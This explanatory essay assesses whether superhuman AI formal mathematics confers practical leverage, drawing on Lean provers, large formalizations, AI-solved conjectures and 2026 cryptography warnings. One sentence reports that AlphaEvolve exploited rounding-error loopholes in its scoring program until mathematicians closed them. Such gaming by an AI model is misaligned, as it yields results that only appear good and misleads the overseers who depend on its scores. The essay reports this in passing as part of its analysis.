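# Whether superhuman formal mathematics would confer real-world leverage

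## What has to be judged, and the terms needed for it

AI systems now prove theorems that the best human mathematicians could not. Two events of late 2026 point in opposite directions on how much practical power this gives. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof changed no practical system. In Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026), the cryptography writer Sophie Schmieg describes its consequences for cryptography as "nothing at all".

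Twelve days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of classified and military networks to replace some of their encryption faster. The NSA and two other federal cyber offices said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography (schemes that should withstand quantum computers) in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. These unpublished results are already changing what governments and companies install, unlike the celebrated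 theorem, which had no practical effect.

### Leverage and exclusive advantage

Leverage here means the ability to change outcomes in the world, which is different from knowing that a statement is true. Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis before anyone could prove it, and the pseudonymous neuroscientist Neuroskeptic (2026), in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, sees little direct importance for science in the proof itself. The surprise was that a machine could find it.

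Leverage can also be open or exclusive. Suppose a prover, meaning any AI system that produces proofs, finds a better way to route delivery trucks. If its owner publishes the method, every haulage firm saves fuel and none gains on its rivals. If the owner keeps the method secret and uses it to run its own fleet, it has an exclusive advantage, meaning leverage that one party has and its rivals lack. The advantage lasts until somebody else finds or steals the method. Even published results can help some firms more than others, since a firm with more computers or trucks can do more with the same theorem.

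Codebreaking depends on exclusivity more than most uses of mathematics do, because a target who learns of the attack can switch to different encryption. Knowledge of the December weaknesses is only partly exclusive. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, but they told the US government, and the public warning gives owners of vulnerable systems a reason to replace them.

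### Formal proof and Lean

An ordinary mathematical paper leaves many small steps for an expert reader to fill in. A formal proof leaves none: its author writes it in a language so precise that a program can check every step. Most AI-written formal proofs are in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. The mathematician Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives as the main reason for using it the large body of verified mathematics already in its library, Mathlib. A complete Lean proof can be as short as this one, from the tutorial overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted*:

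```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  rfl
```

The first line names the theorem and, after the colon, states it. The second line is the proof, where "rfl" stands for reflexivity, the rule that anything equals itself. If somebody changes the statement to 2 = 3 but not the proof, Lean reports an error because the rule no longer applies. The same principle applies throughout the Riemann proof, which is 17 million lines long.

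Lean accepts a proof only if a small component called the kernel approves it (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). During 2026 people found several bugs in the kernel and in other Lean checkers, and Breitner responded by writing a checker that is itself formally proved correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that volunteers ran the Riemann proof through that checker, Lean's kernel and several independent checkers written in different programming languages. This is stricter checking than almost any human proof has received.

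A proof checker tests whether a proof establishes the statement exactly as somebody typed it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, contains a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. This version looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no proof of it could pass. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, since the result can be much easier than the intended statement and a proof of it will still pass.

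Engineers face the same problem when they use formal proof on machines and software. They prove that a system meets its specification, the formal statement of what the system should do. According to Lean's manual, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, once engineers have described a system in mathematical terms, showing that it works correctly is hardly different from proving a theorem. Engineers are still responsible for the description.

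Automatic checking also helps explain why AI has advanced so fast in this field. In training by trial and error, a system makes many attempts, and the process strengthens whatever scores well. Scoring is usually slow or unreliable. Human graders take time and a plausible wrong answer can fool them, while a biology experiment may take months and return a noisy result. Lean, by contrast, checks proofs at the speed of a computer. Course notes from Imperial College London compare a theorem in a proof assistant to a level of a puzzle game, which fairly describes the AI system's task. Neuroskeptic points out that a system can also make partial progress by proving small lemmas as stepping stones and relying on each of them completely. Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind, in an endorsement on Lean's website, names verification as one of the features that made the company's prover AlphaProof possible.

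### Growing costs and bits of security

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, and computer scientists judge it largely by how the number of steps grows with the input size, n. The table gives the number of steps for three rates of growth.

| Input size n | n² steps | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

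At a billion steps a second, the n³ procedure takes a thousandth of a second on an input of size 100. The 2ⁿ procedure takes 13 days at size 50 and about 40 trillion years at size 100. Adding computers does not close a gap that large, but a better algorithm sometimes can.

An asymptotic improvement slows the growth of an algorithm's running time as its input gets larger, but it may save time only on very large inputs. Suppose that, for an input of size n, an old algorithm takes n³ steps and a new one takes 1,000 × n². The new one is slower for every input smaller than 1,000. If the 1,000 were 10³⁰, the new algorithm would still be better in theory but slower on every input that will ever occur. Computer scientists call such an algorithm galactic. Mathematics can also end the search for a faster method with a hardness result, which is a proof that a problem has no efficient algorithm, usually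 based on an unproved assumption.

Cryptographers rely on the last column of the table. A scheme has n bits of security if the best known attack on it needs about 2ⁿ operations. A common target is 128 bits. A machine doing 10¹⁸ operations a second, roughly the scale of the largest supercomputers, would need about 11 trillion years to carry out that attack. Each lost bit halves the work. If a new attack cut the figure to 100 bits, the same machine would still need 40,000 years; at 60 bits it would need about a second. Cryptographers may call a scheme broken at 100 bits, even though nobody can yet read a message protected by it. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) relays a caution from the security expert Bruce Schneier that cryptographers define "broken" differently from most people.

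Key length and bits of security are different quantities. A 3,072-bit key for RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, gives only about 128 bits of security, because attackers have far better methods than trying every key. Security is defined by the best *known* attack, so cryptanalysis, the search for mathematical weaknesses in ciphers and signature schemes, can lower the number of bits without faster computers.

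### From theorem to effect

Several things can stop a theorem on its way to a practical result. They are easiest to handle as questions.

1. Is there a use? The prime number theorem of 1896 has one. It puts the number of primes below x at roughly x divided by the natural logarithm of x, and so, as Schmieg explains, it predicts how many random numbers a program must try before it hits a prime for an encryption key. For numbers of 1,024 bits the answer is about 710. The Riemann hypothesis tightens the margin of error on the count of primes, and key generators have no need of the extra precision.
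2. Does it work at real sizes, or only at sizes nobody meets?
3. Does a hard limit intervene? The limit may be a hardness result or a law of physics. No routing algorithm delivers a message faster than light.
4. Does the mathematical model fit the world? A mathematical model is a set of equations or rules that stands for a real system. An exact solution to the wrong equations is still wrong about the system.
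5. Is data missing? Perfect equations for an epidemic are of little use to a health ministry that does not know how many people are infected today.
6. Who else has it?
7. Can anyone deploy it? Deployment takes money, equipment, permission and time. The NSA's December advisory asks operators to triage equipment that they cannot patch, as Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports. For such equipment, better mathematics means new hardware.

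For most of these questions, a bad answer means the result confers no leverage. If the only problem is that rivals have the same result, it still confers leverage, but no exclusive advantage.

The chance of getting through the chain also differs between one theorem and a machine that produces theorems in bulk. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, by Xena's count. If, for illustration, one result in a thousand gets past every obstacle, a single theorem has a 0.1% chance of mattering, while a batch of 722 has about an even chance of containing at least one that does. The figure for the batch assumes that results fail independently, which is generous. If a whole field lacks data, every theorem in it fails for the same reason, and proving more of them does not help.

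### The bottleneck formula

Suppose mathematics takes a share f of a project's time. If the mathematics became instant, the rest of the work, a share of 1 − f, would still take as long as before, so the project would speed up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − f). That limit is about 1.11 when f is 10%, which would shorten a ten-year project to nine years, and 2 when f is 50%. Computer scientists call this reasoning Amdahl's law and use it to estimate the gain from adding processors to a computer.

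The real gain is often smaller. If the machine does the mathematics ten times faster instead of instantly, a project with f at 50% runs 1.82 times as fast. If the mathematicians work while everyone else is waiting for laboratory results, removing that work saves no time. So f should include only the time the rest of the project spends waiting for the mathematics.

The formula's limit holds only for a fixed list of tasks, and new mathematics may make a different project possible. Until the 1970s, two parties who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, often by courier. Almost none of the delay was mathematical, so the formula would have put the possible gain near zero. Then in 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line, which made the courier's journey unnecessary. The formula is therefore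 a sound guide to how much faster an existing plan can go, but it doesn't limit what a different plan might achieve.

### Two positions

On one view, superhuman mathematics would bring real-world power. Codes, algorithms, physics and much of engineering draw on mathematics, and a machine far better than human mathematicians could choose problems for their usefulness, whereas people in the field tend to choose them for their depth. It would need only a few large successes, each replacing one project with another. The December warnings are the best evidence so far, because the weaknesses had always been there but human experts had not publicly reported them. Neuroskeptic, who is otherwise doubtful, thinks progress in physics will probably come quickly. Others go much further. Tudor Achim, chief executive of the prover company Harmonic, predicts on Lean's website that "mathematical superintelligence"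 will be critical in aerospace, cars and medical technology, though Achim has a product to sell. Romero (2026) considers the Riemann proof alone enough to justify the title *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

The opposing view is that other constraints would absorb most of the gain. Neuroskeptic argues that the bottleneck in the biological and social sciences is almost never a lack of proofs, which amounts to saying that f is close to zero there. Scientists in those fields need data, which they can never be perfectly sure of, and no equivalent of Lean exists to check a claim about a living cell. Competitors also catch up, and Anthropic and OpenAI themselves warn that labs outside the United States are doing this research too. The December findings do little to undermine this view, because cryptography is an unusually favorable case. A cipher is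 a mathematical object, so the mathematical model fits it exactly, and an attacker often has all the data the attack requires. Hardly any other target of practical importance offers these advantages.

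## Establishing what machine provers can do

How much power superhuman mathematics brings depends first on what the machines can prove and how much help they need. The best-documented prover is AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind tried on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes its method. Newer systems are far stronger, but several reuse parts of its design.

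### How AlphaProof learns and searches

AlphaProof learns by trial and error, so it needs a huge supply of problems written in Lean. People had written few, so DeepMind's researchers trained a version of Gemini to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. They started with about a million problems, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). The journal's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), puts the output at 80 million formal statements. A wrong translation does little harm at this stage because AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, so even a false one gives it practice.

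The search for a proof goes one step at a time. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) presents a small open prover whose search closely follows AlphaProof's, and describes that search in detail. At each step, the prover has a list of goals still to prove. A neural network suggests tactics, which are Lean commands such as "use induction", and estimates how much of the proof remains. Lean runs each suggested tactic immediately. If the tactic is invalid, the prover discards it; otherwise, Lean returns the remaining goals.

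To prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n², a prover can use the induction tactic, which replaces the claim with two goals. The first is the case n = 0, which a single simplification finishes. The second is to show that if the claim holds for n, adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, gives (n + 1)². This requires one tactic to substitute n² for the sum of the first n terms and another to do the algebra. The possible proofs form a tree. When a tactic splits a goal in two, the prover must prove both parts, but when several tactics could finish the same goal, only one has to succeed. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that the search mostly explores the branches that the network rates highly but also tries some of the others.

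A search that ends without a complete proof earns no reward. In Kripner and Straka's version, the score for a complete proof is the negative of its tree's depth, so the example above, whose longest chain has three tactics, scores −3. This favors short proofs and proofs that split into independent parts. The prover then trains on the proofs it has found, which improves its suggestions and lets it solve harder problems. Kripner and Straka's system also spends less time on theorems that it always proves or has never proved, so that it practices at the edge of its ability.

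AlphaProof keeps learning after it receives a problem if the problem is among the hardest. It generates millions of variants, tries to prove them, trains on the proofs it finds, and then returns to the original. This takes a lot of compute because the system is in effect doing a new round of training for a single problem.

Part of the work happened outside Lean. Problem 2 in 2024 asked for all pairs of positive integers with a certain property, and the answer, which is the single pair (1, 1), has to be known before the theorem to be proved can be written down. *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a Lean community thread opened by Wieser (2025), quotes a passage of the *Nature* paper saying that the researchers had Gemini generate hundreds of candidate answers. AlphaProof then had to prove the right one.

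### The olympiads of 2024 and 2025

People translated the 2024 contest problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem. These included the hardest problem of the contest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system that combines a language model with a symbolic reasoning engine, solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving the formal version. Its key step was to add a point to the original figure. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

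Four perfect solutions at seven points each gave 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold, which 58 contestants won. The students had two sessions of four and a half hours, whereas the machines took minutes over one problem and up to three days over the others. The medal comparison is therefore fair for the quality of the proofs but not for speed. AlphaProof also used more than ten thousand times as much computing as Kripner and Straka used to train and run their much weaker prover.

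In 2025, general reasoning models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, without using Lean, and each solved five of the six problems for 35 points. MiniMax's *MaxProof* lists several other systems that soon reached gold level, including DeepSeek-Math-V2, the first with openly available weights.

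Working in ordinary language removes the need for translation, and a general model can draw on everything in its training data. But somebody then has to check the proof. Human judges graded the 2025 olympiad answers, and *Aristotle* (2025), which describes a prover from the company Harmonic, argues that checking a complicated proof in prose can be almost as hard as writing one. Judges can grade six olympiad answers, but they could not check the volume of argument that provers were producing a year later, which is the main reason Lean remained in use.

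### Provers that combine prose and Lean

Aristotle and Seed-Prover, a system from the Chinese company ByteDance, also reached gold level on the 2025 problems, with proofs in Lean. Both use reasoning in ordinary language to break a problem into smaller ones, and both learn from Lean's feedback. Aristotle builds a proof step by step in a tree search, as AlphaProof does, with the informal reasoning as a guide, whereas Seed-Prover writes a whole proof, submits it to Lean and revises it until Lean accepts it.

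Seed-Prover also organizes its work around lemmas. To prove that 1 + 2 = 3, it might first prove 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + (1 + 1) = 3 as separate lemmas and then combine them. According to *Seed-Prover* (2025), the system can then identify which parts remain unproved, and a lemma from one failed attempt can help another attempt succeed.

These systems soon solved nearly all the problems in the contest benchmarks. Seed-Prover solved 99.6% of MiniF2F, a standard set of olympiad and undergraduate problems. On the 2025 Putnam, a very difficult contest for North American undergraduates, its successor solved 11 of the 12 problems, and two other Lean systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, solved all 12, as *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports. In December 2025, *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) stated that the system could not contribute to mathematics as human experts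 do, because research, unlike self-contained contest problems, depends on combining ideas from many papers. General models were doing such research within a year, as the Riemann proof shows.

Google DeepMind has since combined the two approaches in AlphaProof Nexus, which *OEIS Open* (2026) describes. Gemini writes proof sketches, which are Lean files with gaps marked "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Many agents revise a shared pool of sketches and hand individual gaps to AlphaProof until one sketch has no gaps left. In tests by *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark of research-level statements, Gemini did worse than the combined system, with or without Lean tools. On one problem set, the Gemini model behind Nexus solved 22.2%, AlphaProof alone 48.7%, and a development version of Nexus 66.0%. On a second set, of open problems, all three solved nothing in their first low-budget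 runs, but larger runs later solved several.

### Two very large formalizations

Teams of agents produced the largest Lean proofs of 2026. Each team consisted of many copies of a general model working in parallel, and each copy could write files and run Lean. The two most notable projects formalized proofs that mathematicians had already published, so the agents had to fill in every step but did not have to discover the theorem.

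In August, agents running an internal Anthropic model formalized Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles had published the first correct proof in 1995, and Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading a multi-year effort to formalize it in Lean since 2024. In October, the company Axiom Math published a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification is the complete list of these building blocks, and its original proof runs to about 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

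The table sets these beside a second Fermat run, which Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reported in November.

| | Fermat, first run | Fermat, second run | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 24 days |
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 | dozens |
| People | one researcher giving occasional directions | nobody steering | 31 named contributors |
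| Starting material | the goal, Lean's library Mathlib, parts of two earlier Lean projects | 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence outline, definitions, 47 proved lemmas | a plan drawn from 139 papers and books |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | about 1.9 million | 43.1 million |

The first Fermat run succeeded only after the team changed how the agents worked together. Anthropic reports that in earlier attempts the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating. The team solved this with Prove2Me, a platform from a group at Columbia University's DAPLab, which keeps every statement in one shared structure and records which others it depends on (DAPLab 2026). Agents could then look up which unproved statements were ready to work on. They generated about six billion tokens (words or parts of words) and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems. On the morning of the fifth day, the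 agents estimated in their shared plan that the rest of Mazur's theorem, a major component, would take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening.

The second run did not use Prove2Me and used a third as many tokens. A newer model, general programming tools and a shared database were enough to coordinate 1,000 agents. But the 60 statements included 59 milestones on a route already known to work, and the lemmas came from the first run, so 28.7 hours is not the time needed to formalize a theorem of this difficulty from nothing. Nobody has published a run that separates the effect of the better model from that of the head start.

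According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard thinks the first run reveals nothing about mathematics and a great deal about formalization. The group theory project did yield some mathematics. Axiom's team found 34 noteworthy places where the argument had to depart from the published record, and proved one new result. The most serious problem was in a published argument for one component, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton and colleagues avoided the problem by taking another route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The classification itself still holds, but human experts had relied for decades on a proof with a faulty part, which took 24 days to find and repair.

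### Reading a capability report

These announcements are hard to compare because they differ in ways that can change the meaning of a result: who chose the problem, how much people helped, what the computing cost, whether the formal statement was the intended one, and how many failures went unreported.

Solving ten problems named in advance shows more than announcing ten successes from a thousand attempts. The olympiad is a good test in this respect because outsiders set the problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also used a list fixed in advance, made up of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The selection criteria matter too. Anyone can submit problems to Lean's public leaderboard, where they are reviewed, but preference goes to those with a known solution in ordinary mathematics. AxiomProver's lead on it in September 2026, with 264 problems solved, is therefore evidence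 of skill at formalization more than at discovery.

"Autonomous" work can involve a good deal of human help, so a count of human prompts is useful. According to a project page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, a mathematician gave AI agents 229 prompts over ten days to formalize a theorem in plasma physics, in 10,445 lines. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives no such count, but reports that people wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line goal. Their messages were about priorities, such as a request to finish Mazur's theorem soon. Nobody steered the second Fermat run, but it was given 59 milestones that already outlined most of the proof.

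Reported costs can mislead because developers often average them over successful attempts only. If a system spends $100 per attempt and succeeds one time in ten, each solution costs $1,000 on average, but the reported cost would be $100. *h1* (2026) reports costs this way when it compares the newer prover h1 with AlphaProof Nexus on six Erdős problems. On one problem, every attempt by h1 ran into Lean's time limits, so there was no cost per success to report and the cost comparison leaves that problem out. The success rates, which include it, are 68.75% for h1 and 71.67% for Nexus on a single attempt. The h1 system has the higher rate, 79.73%, only when it gets three attempts and Nexus gets one.

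*FrontierMath Erdős* calculates that one solution costs about $10,000, given a budget of $300 per problem and a success rate of 3%. That is cheap for an open problem that somebody cares about. Further attempts solved more, but 63 of the 68 problems were still open at the end. Only the newest model in the study solved any. Failure rates like this one quickly become outdated, so the month of a test matters as much as the score.

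The failures can be harder to see without formal checking. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites an earlier sweep of Erdős problems in which Google DeepMind's graders examined 200 candidate solutions and found only 13 (6.5%) "meaningfully correct". It presents Lean as the remedy. Lean would reject every faulty argument, but it would accept a valid proof of a misread question.

The formal statement still has to be checked. This was easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, because it fits on one line, Mathlib already contained an agreed version, and a program confirmed that the two matched. The proof also had no "sorry" left in it and used only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out the simplest ways of cheating. The 29,500 intermediate statements didn't need the same scrutiny, because a badly chosen lemma cannot make a false final theorem pass. Agents reviewed many of them to save effort and caught several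 false ones early. A person only has to read the final statement and every definition it depends on. That takes much longer for the classification of finite simple groups, because somebody has to correctly define the 18 infinite families and 26 exceptional groups in its statement. Statements of recent conjectures are riskier still, because few people have examined them.

### Beyond proving a given statement

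Besides proving theorems, mathematicians choose problems, invent concepts and explain results, and machines have not advanced equally in all of these tasks. They are best at proving statements they are given. By the end of 2026 they had surpassed the best humans on some of the most famous ones, though the Erdős results show that they were far from certain to succeed on any particular problem.

There is little evidence on whether machine provers can choose problems, because almost every public success answers a question that people had posed, from one Fermat posed around 1637 to contest problems. *VALG* (2026), a paper on an AI system for research in the theory of machine learning, points out that formal provers generally take their target as fixed and do not judge whether a revised statement still answers the question that prompted the research. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in *FrontierMath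 Erdős*, says that finding the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. An inability to choose problems may be less of an obstacle to practical leverage than to mathematics as a science. A prover that can only answer questions would still be valuable to cryptographers and engineers, who already know many precise questions whose answers they would use.

Machines invent what a given goal requires. The Fermat agents wrote their own definitions and intermediate statements, though they followed a known route, and Anthropic says the work on the Riemann hypothesis produced new mathematics. It is harder to create a concept that other people build a field around, as they did with the mathematical concept of a group. Mathematicians usually need years to recognize such a concept, and AI-written research mathematics is too recent for anyone to judge whether it contains one.

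Machines have improved less at explaining proofs than at producing them. General models can write readable arguments, as their olympiad answers showed, but nobody can read 13 million lines of Lean. In early 2026, Axiom had AxiomProver produce the formal proofs and human mathematicians write the articles around them. By May, five leading journals had accepted papers made this way, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). Formal proofs can also be fragile. Timothy Chow reported in the thread on AlphaProof that he copied one of the paper's proofs into Lean and got an error, apparently because a Lean tactic had changed since the machine wrote the proof.

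Developers have begun to make formal proofs easier to reuse. Most of the Fermat proof is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept, but Buzzard judges it robust enough for others to build on. *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a library meant for reuse, which Axiom released in November 2026 and which formalizes a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. An engineer can apply a theorem knowing only its statement and that Lean has checked the proof, but adapting the method to a slightly different problem requires either understanding why the proof works or running the prover again.

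## Tracing what followed from AI solutions of open problems

Most consequences of a solved problem stay inside mathematics. Mathematicians often prove theorems of the form "if this conjecture is true, then …", and the quickest consequence of proving the conjecture is that these theorems become unconditional. Over the following weeks or years, other mathematicians may write follow-up papers or apply the method elsewhere. A solution can also change what mathematicians do and whom universities hire. It confers real-world leverage only when it leads somebody outside mathematics, such as an engineer or a programmer, to do something differently.

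An AI solution of an open problem makes a conditional theorem unconditional only if the new proof covers everything the theorem assumed. A follow-up paper that merely cites the solution is weak evidence of influence, and citation counts mean less now that AI systems can write hundreds of papers. Evidence of practical use should include a changed program, product or technical standard. The change should also depend on the proof, since people who already believed the conjecture could have acted on it years earlier.

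### The Erdős problems and AlphaEvolve in 2025

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than a thousand problems left by Paul Erdős. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them, but it had found published papers that already contained the solutions. Bloom lists a problem as open when he knows of no solution, so a problem listed as open may already have been solved.

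People make the same mistake without AI. That month Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon disproved an Erdős conjecture that carried a $1,000 prize, then discovered that Marshall Hall had published a different counterexample in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem. They had ChatGPT write a Lean proof of both counterexamples. Finding forgotten solutions is evidence of skill at searching rather than proving, but a machine that can do it is still useful, because an engineer who needs an answer does not care whether it is new.

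AI systems have since solved other Erdős problems outright, and the list has become a standard test of provers. The solutions have led to corrected entries on Bloom's site and formal versions of many statements, but they have no known practical use.

A second 2025 project led to more new mathematics. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner ran AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve searches for good constructions and does not itself write proofs. A language model writes programs that build mathematical objects, a scoring program measures each object, and the system keeps and varies the best programs. AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on most of the problems and beat it on several. It also exploited loopholes in the scoring, such as rounding errors, until the mathematicians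 closed them.

Some of the constructions led to theorems. One construction produced Kakeya sets over finite fields, which are small sets that contain a line in every direction. Another Google system proved that the construction works in general, and AlphaProof formalized the proof. Tao developed a related construction into a separate paper. AlphaEvolve's practical gains came from different problems, such as scheduling work in Google's data centers, where a better score is itself the improvement engineers want.

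### Answers from 2026 with no users waiting

Engineers rarely need the answer to a famous general question, because they work with special cases they can solve or check directly. Several AI results from 2026 illustrate this.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids such as air and water. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, which is one of its seven Millennium Prize problems. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) recounts that OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution on September 8, 2026. The solution is that a smooth flow can "blow up" under a suitable outside force, meaning that some quantity in it becomes infinite in a finite time. *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (Guillen, 2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster had announced a similar result for fluids without friction, found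 with Alpöge, the day before OpenAI's announcement. Aircraft designers and weather forecasters had used the equations for decades without knowing the answer, and the proof gives them no reason to change anything because they check their calculations against measurements.

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. His unit distance conjecture was that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. An OpenAI model disproved this in 2026 with arrangements drawn from algebraic number theory. The result gives geometers a new source of examples, but no known technology depends on this number.

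The Jacobian conjecture, which AI also settled in 2026, concerns maps given by polynomials. The Jacobian determinant, a quantity from calculus, indicates whether a map can be undone near a given point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the original completely. The conjecture for all dimensions is equivalent to the Dixmier conjecture, which concerns an algebra used in quantum mechanics, so one answer settled both. A programmer who needs to undo a particular map can compute the inverse and test it.

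OpenAI's release of October 6 contained a proof that L = BPL, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed that month in "The Mathocalypse". L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve with very little memory, proportional to the logarithm of the input size. For an input with a billion entries, that is a small multiple of 30 bits, enough to remember a few positions in the input. BPL is the same class for programs that may also use random bits and occasionally err. The theorem means that any such program has a version that needs no random bits and never errs. Programmers gain little from this directly, because random bits are easy to generate and few computers are that short of memory. The same release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, whose main consequences are limits on what algorithms can do.

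In the newest result, which Anthropic posted on December 2, Claude settled the invariant subspace problem with a five-page counterexample, according to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. A square matrix of complex numbers always maps at least one line through the origin into itself. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space likewise maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. Claude constructed an operator that does not. The counterexample doesn't affect engineering computations, which use finite matrices, or the operators that represent measurable quantities in quantum mechanics, which always have such subspaces.

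### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis had far more mathematics waiting for it. It concerns the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Euler found that the same function is a product of terms 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ), one for each prime p, so it encodes the primes. As Key Material explains, mathematicians can extend it to complex values of s. Apart from some trivial zeros, the extended function's zeros all have a real part between 0 and 1. The larger a zero's real part, the further the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Riemann conjectured that every nontrivial zero has real part ½, which would keep the count as close to its expected value as the function allows.

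The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that the zeros stay to the left of some fixed line short of 1. The table puts that line at 0.9 for illustration and ignores logarithmic factors. There are about 4 × 10⁹⁷ primes below 10¹⁰⁰.

| Result | Largest real part of a zero | Possible error in the count of primes below 10¹⁰⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Prime number theorem (1896) | anything below 1 | a small share of the count, with no fixed power |
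| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | 0.9 | about 10⁹⁰ |
| Riemann hypothesis | 0.5 | about 10⁵⁰ |

AI progress on these questions took three months. In August 2026 Anthropic announced a result about the zeta function that Claude had found while trying to prove the full hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged the hypothesis itself no closer to a solution. OpenAI's October release proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that the vast majority of the full hypothesis's consequences already follow from the weaker version. If he is right, the proof of November 20 added fewer new consequences than its fame suggests.

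Alpöge's proof also shows how a method spreads. He recognized a form of an older technique of Stepanov's in one of OpenAI's results, and his own proof descends from that technique. Stepanov had used it to prove an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis about counting the points on a curve. He built a polynomial for which every point is a repeated zero. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if each point is a zero M times over, there are at most d/M points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Claude's decisive idea was to imitate one with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another.

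*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) outlines the rest. The chain yields an upper bound on a weighted sum over the primes. A zero with real part above ½ would eventually make the sum exceed this bound, so no such zero exists. A symmetry of the zeta function pairs each nontrivial zero of real part σ with one of real part 1 − σ, so no nontrivial zero has real part below ½ either.

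The release consisted of about 17.4 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran the proof through several checkers. They also put the standard statement of the hypothesis in a separate file and used two programs to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how David Loeffler and Michael Stoll added the statement to Mathlib. They did this before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit it.

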